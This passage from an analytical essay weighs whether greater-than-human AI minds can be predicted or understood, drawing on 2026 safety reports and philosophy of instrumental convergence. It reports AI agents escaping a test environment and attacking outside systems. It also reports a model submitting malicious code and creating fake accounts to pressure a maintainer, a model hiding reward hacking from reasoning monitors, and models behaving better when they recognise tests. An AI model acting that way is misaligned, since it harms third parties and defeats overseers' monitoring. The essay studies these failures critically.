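Without a theory, developers rely on monitoring. Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI's main bet for monitoring has been to read it. This method depends on not training the reasoning itself. If training rewards only the final result, the model gains nothing by leaving a bad plan out of its reasoning, so the reasoning should be fairly honest. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, because showing it would have put the company under pressure to make it look nice.

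He reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise much of that, so less of the reasoning is protected from supervision. The models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning down, which leaves a monitor with less to read. He thinks researchers may be able to fix some of this. Mowshowitz (2026) is more worried. His commentary, also called *An Alien Mind*, describes the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as alarming.

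Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the grader's designers did not intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

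If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

The penalty made the model less likely to write about a shortcut, while the reward for a high score still favoured taking one. Together they encouraged the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, which did not require any wish to deceive.

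This was a single small run that Google did not use for any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning remained useful. Google concluded that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding this will be harder than it sounds if Pachocki is right that supervised messages and private reasoning are blending together.

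Cheng also points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control the content of their own reasoning. This suggests that the ability does not simply rise with general intelligence. When Google released the model, the test did not exist and nobody had thought to measure this ability, so nobody knew that the model was unusual in a way relevant to safety.

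### Two incidents in 2026

In mid-2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, without being told to, broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models in response. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to one boundary, against manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. They had apparently learned a specific prohibition better than the general principle behind it.

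The other incident involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm resulted. It had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so ordinary users would not have had access to the model in this state. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

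In some later versions of the scenario, the institute told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often answered that it would. The model attacked even though it could recognise the harm, so an interview about its values would have given a misleadingly good impression.

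Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may come from better values or from behaving better when they recognise a test.

There were other accidents like these. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing. Kahn reports that another group of OpenAI agents took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI did not disclose the incident.

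The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet predict what their systems will do in unfamiliar settings, but much weaker evidence for minds with incomprehensible goals. People also break into computers and invent supporters, and investigators could describe the agents' behaviour in ordinary language once they had looked at it. The agents seem to have pursued tasks that people gave them, using means that those people would have forbidden. Someone who wants to slow AI down can reasonably cite these cases, but they support an argument about poor control of fairly understandable systems. That argument extends to Vinge's strong superhumanity, a difference in the kind of mind, only if one assumes that the systems will change a great deal.

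### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect that change to come quickly. It could also make AI systems harder to understand. People who design a system at least know what they tried to do, but if an AI designs it, they may understand neither the designer nor its product. A flaw in one generation could also shape the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build itself could do enormous good but might also raise the risk of people losing control, which would make the methods for securing and monitoring it much more important.

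OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns that this doesn't mean research is going three times faster. The figure measures how long agents run, in units of eight hours, so an agent that spends all day on a useless experiment adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery. Researchers' spending on agents has the same weakness as a measure. Kahn reports that in mid-August the median researcher spent more than $600 a day and those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000, but high spending can accompany low output.

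OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has better evidence because it looks at whether agents finish their work. In October, agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise since March could come from better choices.

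A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to increases in its computing power and investment.

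Both companies can be right, because automating part of a job speeds up the whole job less than one might expect. Suppose AI does a fraction p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. The work then takes 1 − p of the time it used to, and the speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

If AI agents did 46% of research work instantly, research would go about 1.9 times faster. But OpenAI's 46% covers only certain tasks, and agents take time to do them. People also have to check the results, and experiments have to wait for chips. The real gain could easily be too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes of progress.

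The same formula shows why Google's finding shouldn't be too reassuring. At p = 0.9 research goes ten times faster, and at 0.99 a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks that only people could do. A company could automate its research steadily for years with little effect on its overall pace, and then speed up enormously. Limited computing power might still prevent this. Pachocki himself says that better algorithms tend to come from more computing power, and researchers who think a hundred times faster would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

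Google's position was less clear by the end of November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. This seems to contradict the October report, but the article describes self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is a much weaker condition than Good's loop, in which the machine does the designing. Things may also have changed in six weeks, although an interview is weaker evidence than a technical report.

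None of these sources describes a loop that runs without people. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also admits, in a passage Kahn quotes, that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that progress at the present speed could lead to full self-improvement.

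He also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but prioritizes automating AI research, including alignment research. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that developers can choose which abilities to improve, and he wishes they would choose differently. If so, self-improvement is partly a decision, and people who want more time to understand AI could ask for it without asking for an end to all AI progress.

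### Looking inside

Developers can examine an AI model in ways that nobody can examine a brain, with or without an implant. They know the value of every parameter, and they can rerun the model under identical conditions with one part changed to see what difference it makes. Interpretability researchers use this access to figure out how models work internally.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This showed that the model had planned ahead, although it writes only one word at a time.

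They also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1, presumably because it had learned to explain addition from human texts, separately from learning to add. Examining the model's internal workings therefore gave a more accurate account of this calculation than asking the model did.

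*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) addresses the problem of goals more directly. The researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI answers, and to keep quiet about it. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, searches of the training data and clever questioning. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging evidence that people can sometimes discover an objective that a model does not reveal. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents connected with it. An objective that arose by accident in a more capable model would probably leave fewer clues.

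The main difficulty is scale. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the prompts were short. A model that works for days on a research project does far more computation than one that finishes a couplet. At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to developing methods that help with particular safety problems. For 2026 and after, Pachocki similarly hopes to train monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Such a monitor might detect deception without anyone understanding the whole model, if its designers can find a way to check the monitor's accuracy.

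### Checking without understanding

In mathematics, people have trusted a proof that they have not understood. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would need about 590 days to read it.

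They could do so because the proof was in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. People can accept the proof without following the argument, as long as they trust the kernel and make sure that the statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel is short enough for experts to examine, and others can write their own versions independently. If someone had written the statement wrongly, Lean would still have accepted a valid proof of it.

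This check would make the result equally certain whatever goals Claude had, even if it had found the proof in a way that no human will ever grasp. Understanding can also come later. On 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, more than two hundred times shorter, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. Mathematicians may well learn from the short version what they could not learn from the long one.

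A similar check on a mind's goals would need a precise definition of acceptable goals, and nobody has one. A computer cannot test the statement "The model never harms people" because someone would have to define harm for every situation, including those that nobody has imagined. To the extent that a model has goals, they are also spread across its parameters and reflected in its behavior, rather than written down as a separate text.

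Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network even when they don't understand how it works. For small image classifiers, they have proved that no slight change to the pixels of a certain picture will change the label. But this is a simple property of a small network, and the methods require enormous amounts of computation as networks grow. Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still have to find a way to state the right property.

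For now developers mostly rely on tests, which give weaker assurance. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. More testing lowers this upper limit, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption is in doubt because newer Claude models have said they were being tested, and a much more capable system would meet situations that no tester had thought of.

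People can avoid part of the problem by checking an AI's work instead of its goals. A company could ask an untrusted AI for software and a formal proof that the software does what it should, then use the software only if the proof passes a check. This would make even an AI that thinks very strangely useful for mathematics and some engineering. It would not help much with planning economic reform or designing the next AI system, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what would make an answer good.

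## Whether the goals of a greater mind can be foreseen

When nobody can specify a good answer in advance, people who rely on an AI need some idea of what it will try to do. According to step 2 of the argument for slowing down, they can't know this if the AI's mind is much greater than theirs. But predicting a mind's actions, the outcomes it brings about, and its goals are different tasks, and someone who is very bad at predicting the actions may still be very good at predicting the outcomes.

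### Chess and a drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, gives two examples in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In the first, Garry Kasparov plays chess against an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for either player, because he can only look for the best move he can find himself. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. In the second, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

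*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a state of mind, named after Vernor Vinge, in which we become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the outcome as the program gets smarter. The article compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities that a spectator would give to Deep Blue's moves. The spectator therefore has the same expectations of both programs' moves on every turn. But if Deep Blue plays a move that seemed unlikely, the spectator should suspect that it has found something good, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

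So we can know something about minds smarter than ours. But as Yudkowsky himself points out, these predictions all depend on knowing the goal. If we don't know whether Kasparov is trying to win, to lose, or to arrange his pawns in a pretty pattern, we can infer from his skill only that he will probably succeed at it.

Knowing a mind's goal lets us predict only the part of the outcome that the goal is about. Yudkowsky expects a friend who is driving him to the airport to get him there, but he expects the friend not to run anyone over because he knows that the friend also cares about pedestrians. This extra knowledge isn't needed in chess, because the rules limit what Kasparov can do to win. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example without such limits from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly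 as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of drugs at once. People could have predicted the cure from the goal, but not the tumours.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot infer a greater mind's goals from its intelligence, or assume that a very intelligent being would be wise or kind. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A machine could therefore be enormously intelligent and have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal.

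He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. But he does not think moral truth is an exception. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system might plan superbly without the ability to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

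*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios based on Bostrom's thesis highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence includes values. This seems right about animals, but it is less clear what follows for AI systems, which get their abilities from training and have no comparable needs. The objection also addresses how minds usually arise, not the thesis's claim about which minds could exist. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

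Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it supports step 2 less than it may seem to. A person could in principle want only to count sand, but nobody worries that their neighbour does. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want. The thesis means that people can't count on intelligence to bring good values with it, but it leaves open how much they can learn about a mind's goals in other ways.

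### Design and inheritance

Bostrom thinks people can learn quite a lot, and he gives three grounds for prediction: design, inheritance and instrumental convergence.

The simplest way to predict a greater mind's goals is from its design. If engineers can give a system a stable goal, others can predict that it will pursue that goal. They might predict this before the system exists, by finding out who will build it and what those people want. Similarly, in an early comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom proposed listing the values that influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence appears, and treating each as a forecast of what the world will become. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes this comment in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

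This argument is weak for today's AI, because developers can't confirm which goals their training has produced. Thorstad describes a small system that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such failures to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. To show how far language models have come, he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider Russell's plan of infecting everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

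That answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, which the key collector could not have done. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would act. Claude Mythos 5 also often said that attacking a real software project would be harmful, but attacked in the test anyway.

An enhanced human is different from an AI because nobody designs the person. The maker of an implant chooses what the device does, but the user brings their own goals to it. The main exception would be a device that regulates its user's mood or motivation.

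Inheritance predicts goals much better for enhanced humans. Bostrom was mainly considering a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the original person's motives even after upgrades made it superintelligent. He warns that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. A person with an implant avoids the risks of copying. Someone who wants her children to do well and wants to impress her colleagues will probably want the same things the week after surgery. But even a crude brain stimulator can apparently change a person's tastes, and predictions become less reliable with every upgrade that affects motivation.

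A predictable goal can still be a bad one. An enhanced person would also inherit human ambition and resentment, which is why Vinge feared a "sinister elite". People who want to slow brain-machine interfaces for this reason are relying on what they know about human beings.

A language model also inherits something from people, by imitating the writing in its training data. This inheritance is harder to rely on, because the writing contains every kind of human motive, including those of murderers and swindlers, and later training can strengthen some of these and weaken others.

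### What an agent with unknown goals would do

Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that certain means are useful for almost any end, so that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same instrumental ones. This allows some prediction without knowing an agent's final goals. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. A machine can't count sand or cure malaria after someone switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to preserve itself.

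A modest goal may not do much to limit what an agent does. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, becoming very slightly more certain each time. If it cares about nothing else and loses nothing by using the resources, it has no reason to stop. Humans might threaten such an agent, and they are made of material it could use. Bostrom claims to know only which aims the agent's actions would serve, not what it would do to humans.

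Bostrom's convergence claim is in tension with step 2. If it is true, we can predict something important and bad about minds whose final goals we do not know, so the case for caution rests partly on a prediction and less on ignorance. If it is false, we are more ignorant, but we also lose the main reason to think that a mind with unknown goals would be dangerous and not merely odd. The case for caution therefore depends heavily on how much of the claim is true.

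Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The first, *goal realization*, is that power, money and similar things would help with many goals. The second, *goal pursuit*, is that many intelligent agents will probably try to get these things. The third, *catastrophic goal pursuit*, is that they will try to get so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the fear of an AI takeover, and it does not follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

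Gallow tests the idea with a mathematical model. He assumes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks which choices the agent is then more likely to make. He finds that the agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay it.

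Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He also assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it has some, and he measures its power by the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. This produces a prediction when, for example, an agent faces two doors, the left leading to outcome A and the right to a choice between B and C. Since we don't know which outcome the agent likes best, each has a one-in-three chance of being its favourite. The agent will go right if its favourite is B or C, so the chance that it goes right is two in three. If the right door led to a choice among 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100.

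Real choices are rarely this neat, because each option usually makes some things easier and others harder. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer. His proof holds for any number of outcomes above two, and an example with four shows why. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

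| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: happy with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent will take the veto and the other will take the boost. We can't predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants, and we have assumed that we know nothing about that.

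The problem largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position would serve its goals better, whatever they are. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, unless the agent expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and no agent can hope to get all of it, we can predict much less from convergence.

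The danger therefore depends on how far ahead one system might get. Convergence would be a fairly serious reason to expect trouble if recursive self-improvement gave a single AI an overwhelming lead, but a weaker one if many systems of similar ability had to deal with one another and with us. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and developers are trying hard to make sure they aren't.

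Instrumental convergence adds little to what we already know about enhanced humans. Their goals are not random, and most people do not want to rule the world. A few do, and an implant that put one of them far ahead of everybody else would be dangerous for familiar reasons.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers what he calls a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

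The argument assumes that the person predicts by thought alone. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states a similar rule for chess programs but adds "without machine aid". Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can learn its next move by giving the copy the same position, without getting any better at chess. AI developers can copy their systems too, though a copy thinks no faster than the original.

The proof also requires the person to predict every decision. A weak chess player can often see that a master is about to recapture a queen. In noughts and crosses, where people know perfect play, a superintelligence could not play better than they do. Yampolskiy accepts something like this. He claims only that people can't predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", and he says statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

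He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular program will behave well, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. For trained systems, the bigger obstacle is still stating the right property to prove.

The proof's main weakness as support for step 2 is that it concerns actions, not goals. Yampolskiy says that it holds even if we know the system's final goals, so it can't show that those goals are unknowable. The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue, which was not dangerous even though its programmers could not predict its moves.

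Unpredictable actions are more worrying outside chess because, as Yampolskiy says, most ways to reach a goal there are unsafe. Russell's cancer cure illustrates this problem. It supports Yampolskiy's modest conclusion that AI can never be completely safe, but he also thinks people can make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. He even accepts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

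### Minds that rewrite themselves

In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and human-like motives that enters a loop of upgrades like Good's. The third round takes about half as long as the first, and within weeks the robot has become a completely new kind of being. Bess thinks such beings would be "fundamentally unpredictable", because we have no way of knowing what they will make of themselves.

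Bess does not think built-in moral rules would help. He argues that a machine that can't get around its rules is not truly autonomous and will be much less useful, while an autonomous machine will sooner or later revise its moral code as it sees fit. He concludes that people should put off creating such machines indefinitely, until they are completely certain the machines would do no harm.

This argument is flawed because a mind that can revise its moral code may not want to. A loving father could perhaps train himself to stop caring about his children, but he does not want to, because he cares about them. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. Greater intelligence would help it see this. A machine might therefore keep its original goals, good or bad, through many rounds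 of improvement.

Bostrom himself lists some of the exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. It might want to become more compassionate. It might drop a goal that takes up memory and rarely affects what it does.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals at all. An agent that gives up a goal will fail to achieve it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. One reply, from an online discussion of the paper, uses the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she seems to make her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a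 blue wall but skips a step she needs to take to get one. This reply is convincing for an agent that wants the wall to end up blue, but less so for one that only cares about making progress today.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, also starts from a machine that can rewrite itself, but he makes a definite prediction that any designed superintelligence will eventually give itself an infinite score and become inert. His example is a program that slides numbered tiles into order. It scores 100 − n if the tiles are in order after n steps and −n if they are not. If the program could rewrite this scoring rule, it could give itself an infinite score without moving a tile.

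His conclusion depends on which rule the program uses to judge the change. By the new rule, the rewrite is worth infinity. By the old one, the program has used up a step and left the tiles out of order, which is worth −1. A commenter in the same discussion puts the distinction in symbols. Let V₀ stand for an agent's present values, Vₜ for whatever values it has at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at that time. An agent might try to maximise either of these sums:

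V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that maximises the upper sum will resist changes to its values, as Bostrom expects, while one that maximises the lower sum will want to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy, as Menezes expects.

The ability to rewrite itself is therefore not enough to make a mind unpredictable. If developers could find out how a system evaluates changes to itself, they would have a good idea of how it would use that ability. But present AI systems do not contain a neat formula for their values, and their behaviour may not fit either calculation very well. This is a reason to study how systems evaluate such changes before building one that can redesign itself, and it supports a delay with a definite purpose better than the indefinite one that Bess recommends.

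Bess mentions human enhancement only in passing, but his argument may work better there. People often don't know exactly what they value, and some of their goals conflict. They also knowingly make choices that will change what they care about. Bostrom gives the example of a couple who don't especially like children but decide to have one because they expect to love their own. A person who could edit their own motives might start by removing a craving for cigarettes, then remove jealousy, then grief. They would judge each new change by the values the last one gave them, and might end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. This danger comes from devices that change motivation, so it gives little reason to slow an implant that only moves a cursor.

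### Whether people could come to understand such a mind

Even if we cannot foresee a greater mind's goals today, we might be able to work them out with enough study. The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of this view. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length, he answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. If the difficulty is speed or memory, he argues, we can use computers, just as we have long used pencil and paper. He says that believing some things make sense only to superhumans is no better than believing in the Greek gods.

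David Deutsch bases his argument on the theory of computation. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that a brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory. He reasons that whatever lets a superhuman mind grasp a concept must also be a computation, so a human mind could do it too.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to that theory. He thought that humans are closed to the theory that would explain how brains produce consciousness. McGinn was not writing about superintelligence, but if human thought has such limits, a greater mind might have goals that we could not even state.

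This is hard to settle by example, because nobody can describe an idea that no human can have. Deutsch's argument has a gap, though, because it is possible to run a program without understanding what it does. A reader quoted in the discussion of Deutsch's book points out that a kindergartner could learn to carry out every step of a piece of Boolean logic without knowing what the steps were for. The child may understand the logic one day, but only after developing the ability to do so.

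Roden, like Deutsch, denies that any mind is uninterpretable in principle. But even if they are right, people could understand a mind and still fail to predict it. Deutsch himself told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "Explanation is not the same as prediction". He believes that any true AI would be a person, able in principle to fall in love and to be good or evil. Such a being could change its mind for reasons that made sense to us only afterwards. It is also possible to predict what a mind will do without understanding it. A dog, for example, may know when its owner will come home without having any concept of employment.

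Much of what Deutsch says people can understand is also beyond their reach in practice. Patel asked him whether everyone could really learn quantum computing, given that more than a fifth of American adults can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about the friend's brain prevents it, but he will never want it enough to go through the process of learning. By this standard, humanity might be fully able to understand a superintelligence but never do so.

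A decision about slowing down depends on whether people can understand a system in time. Mathematicians could take as long as they liked over Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof stayed the same while they read it, but a mind that rewrites itself would change while people studied it. If it thought a thousand times faster than its investigators, it could change as much in one year of their work as a thousand years' worth of thinking would allow.

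Deutsch replies that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking just as fast. Nobody knows how to do that yet, and the most direct way would be a brain-machine interface far more advanced than any that exists. His view therefore gives people who worry about strong AI a reason to delay it until such interfaces are ready, but no reason to slow the interfaces.

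## Whether a posthuman future can be judged before it exists

People who delay strong AI until they can understand it will still have to decide whether to build it, because even a perfect forecast of what greater minds would do wouldn't settle whether a world with such minds would be good. Roden doubts that anyone can know this in advance. Supporters of slowing down treat such ignorance as a reason to wait, but Roden thinks it gives people an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

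### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden starts with the system that posthumans would have to leave behind. This system, which he calls the *Wide Human*, consists of people and the tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals they live with. The parts depend on each other. A financial market would stop without people to run it, and people could not do long division without the written numerals and routines that earlier generations left them. By Roden's definition, anything that depends on this system to function and contributes to it is widely human. This includes mobile phones and toothbrushes, although only members of *Homo sapiens* are human in the narrow sense.

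Roden defines a *wide descendant* of this system as anything that a part of it produces through a technical process, plus anything that those products go on to produce. A child with edited genes and an AI designed by another AI would both be wide descendants. A wide descendant becomes posthuman if technical change allows it to leave the system and live independently, or if it descends from something that did. Roden calls this break a *disconnection* and compares it to an animal going feral. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he restricts disconnection to agents, because otherwise an old phone would become posthuman when its owner threw it away.

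By this definition, better abilities don't make anyone posthuman. A person whose implant gave them a perfect memory would still need surgeons, batteries and software updates, and might depend on the Wide Human more than before. Strong AI is more likely to qualify, but only if the power stations and chip factories it needs could run without people. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in 2026 still ran on computers that people owned and repaired.

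The definition also leaves open what posthumans would be like, which leads to what Roden calls the *posthuman impasse*. If our technology might produce posthumans, we seem to have a duty to work out whether that would be good or bad, which Roden calls "accounting" for them. But they might differ from us as much as we differ from other primates, and then we might be unable to judge their lives fairly. Some might not even experience themselves as having a life that can go well or badly, which most human ethics takes for granted. The alternative is to "discount" them by considering only ordinary and modestly enhanced humans, but that would be irresponsible when so much is at stake.

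Roden's example comes from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for anyone with a personal stream of consciousness to keep up, and whole inhabited planets end up as raw material. Readers know this is dreadful because Stross wrote it that way, but Roden argues that people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them how to judge the outcome.

Roden rejects the idea that we can judge each kind of posthuman by which essential human properties it has lost, because he thinks science has no use for essences. A human essence would be a set of properties that nobody could lose and still be human. If moral agency were one of them, for instance, one way to become posthuman would be to stop being a moral agent, which would clearly be a loss. Roden instead treats the Wide Human as a population with a history, as biologists can treat a species.

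### From ignorance to making posthumans

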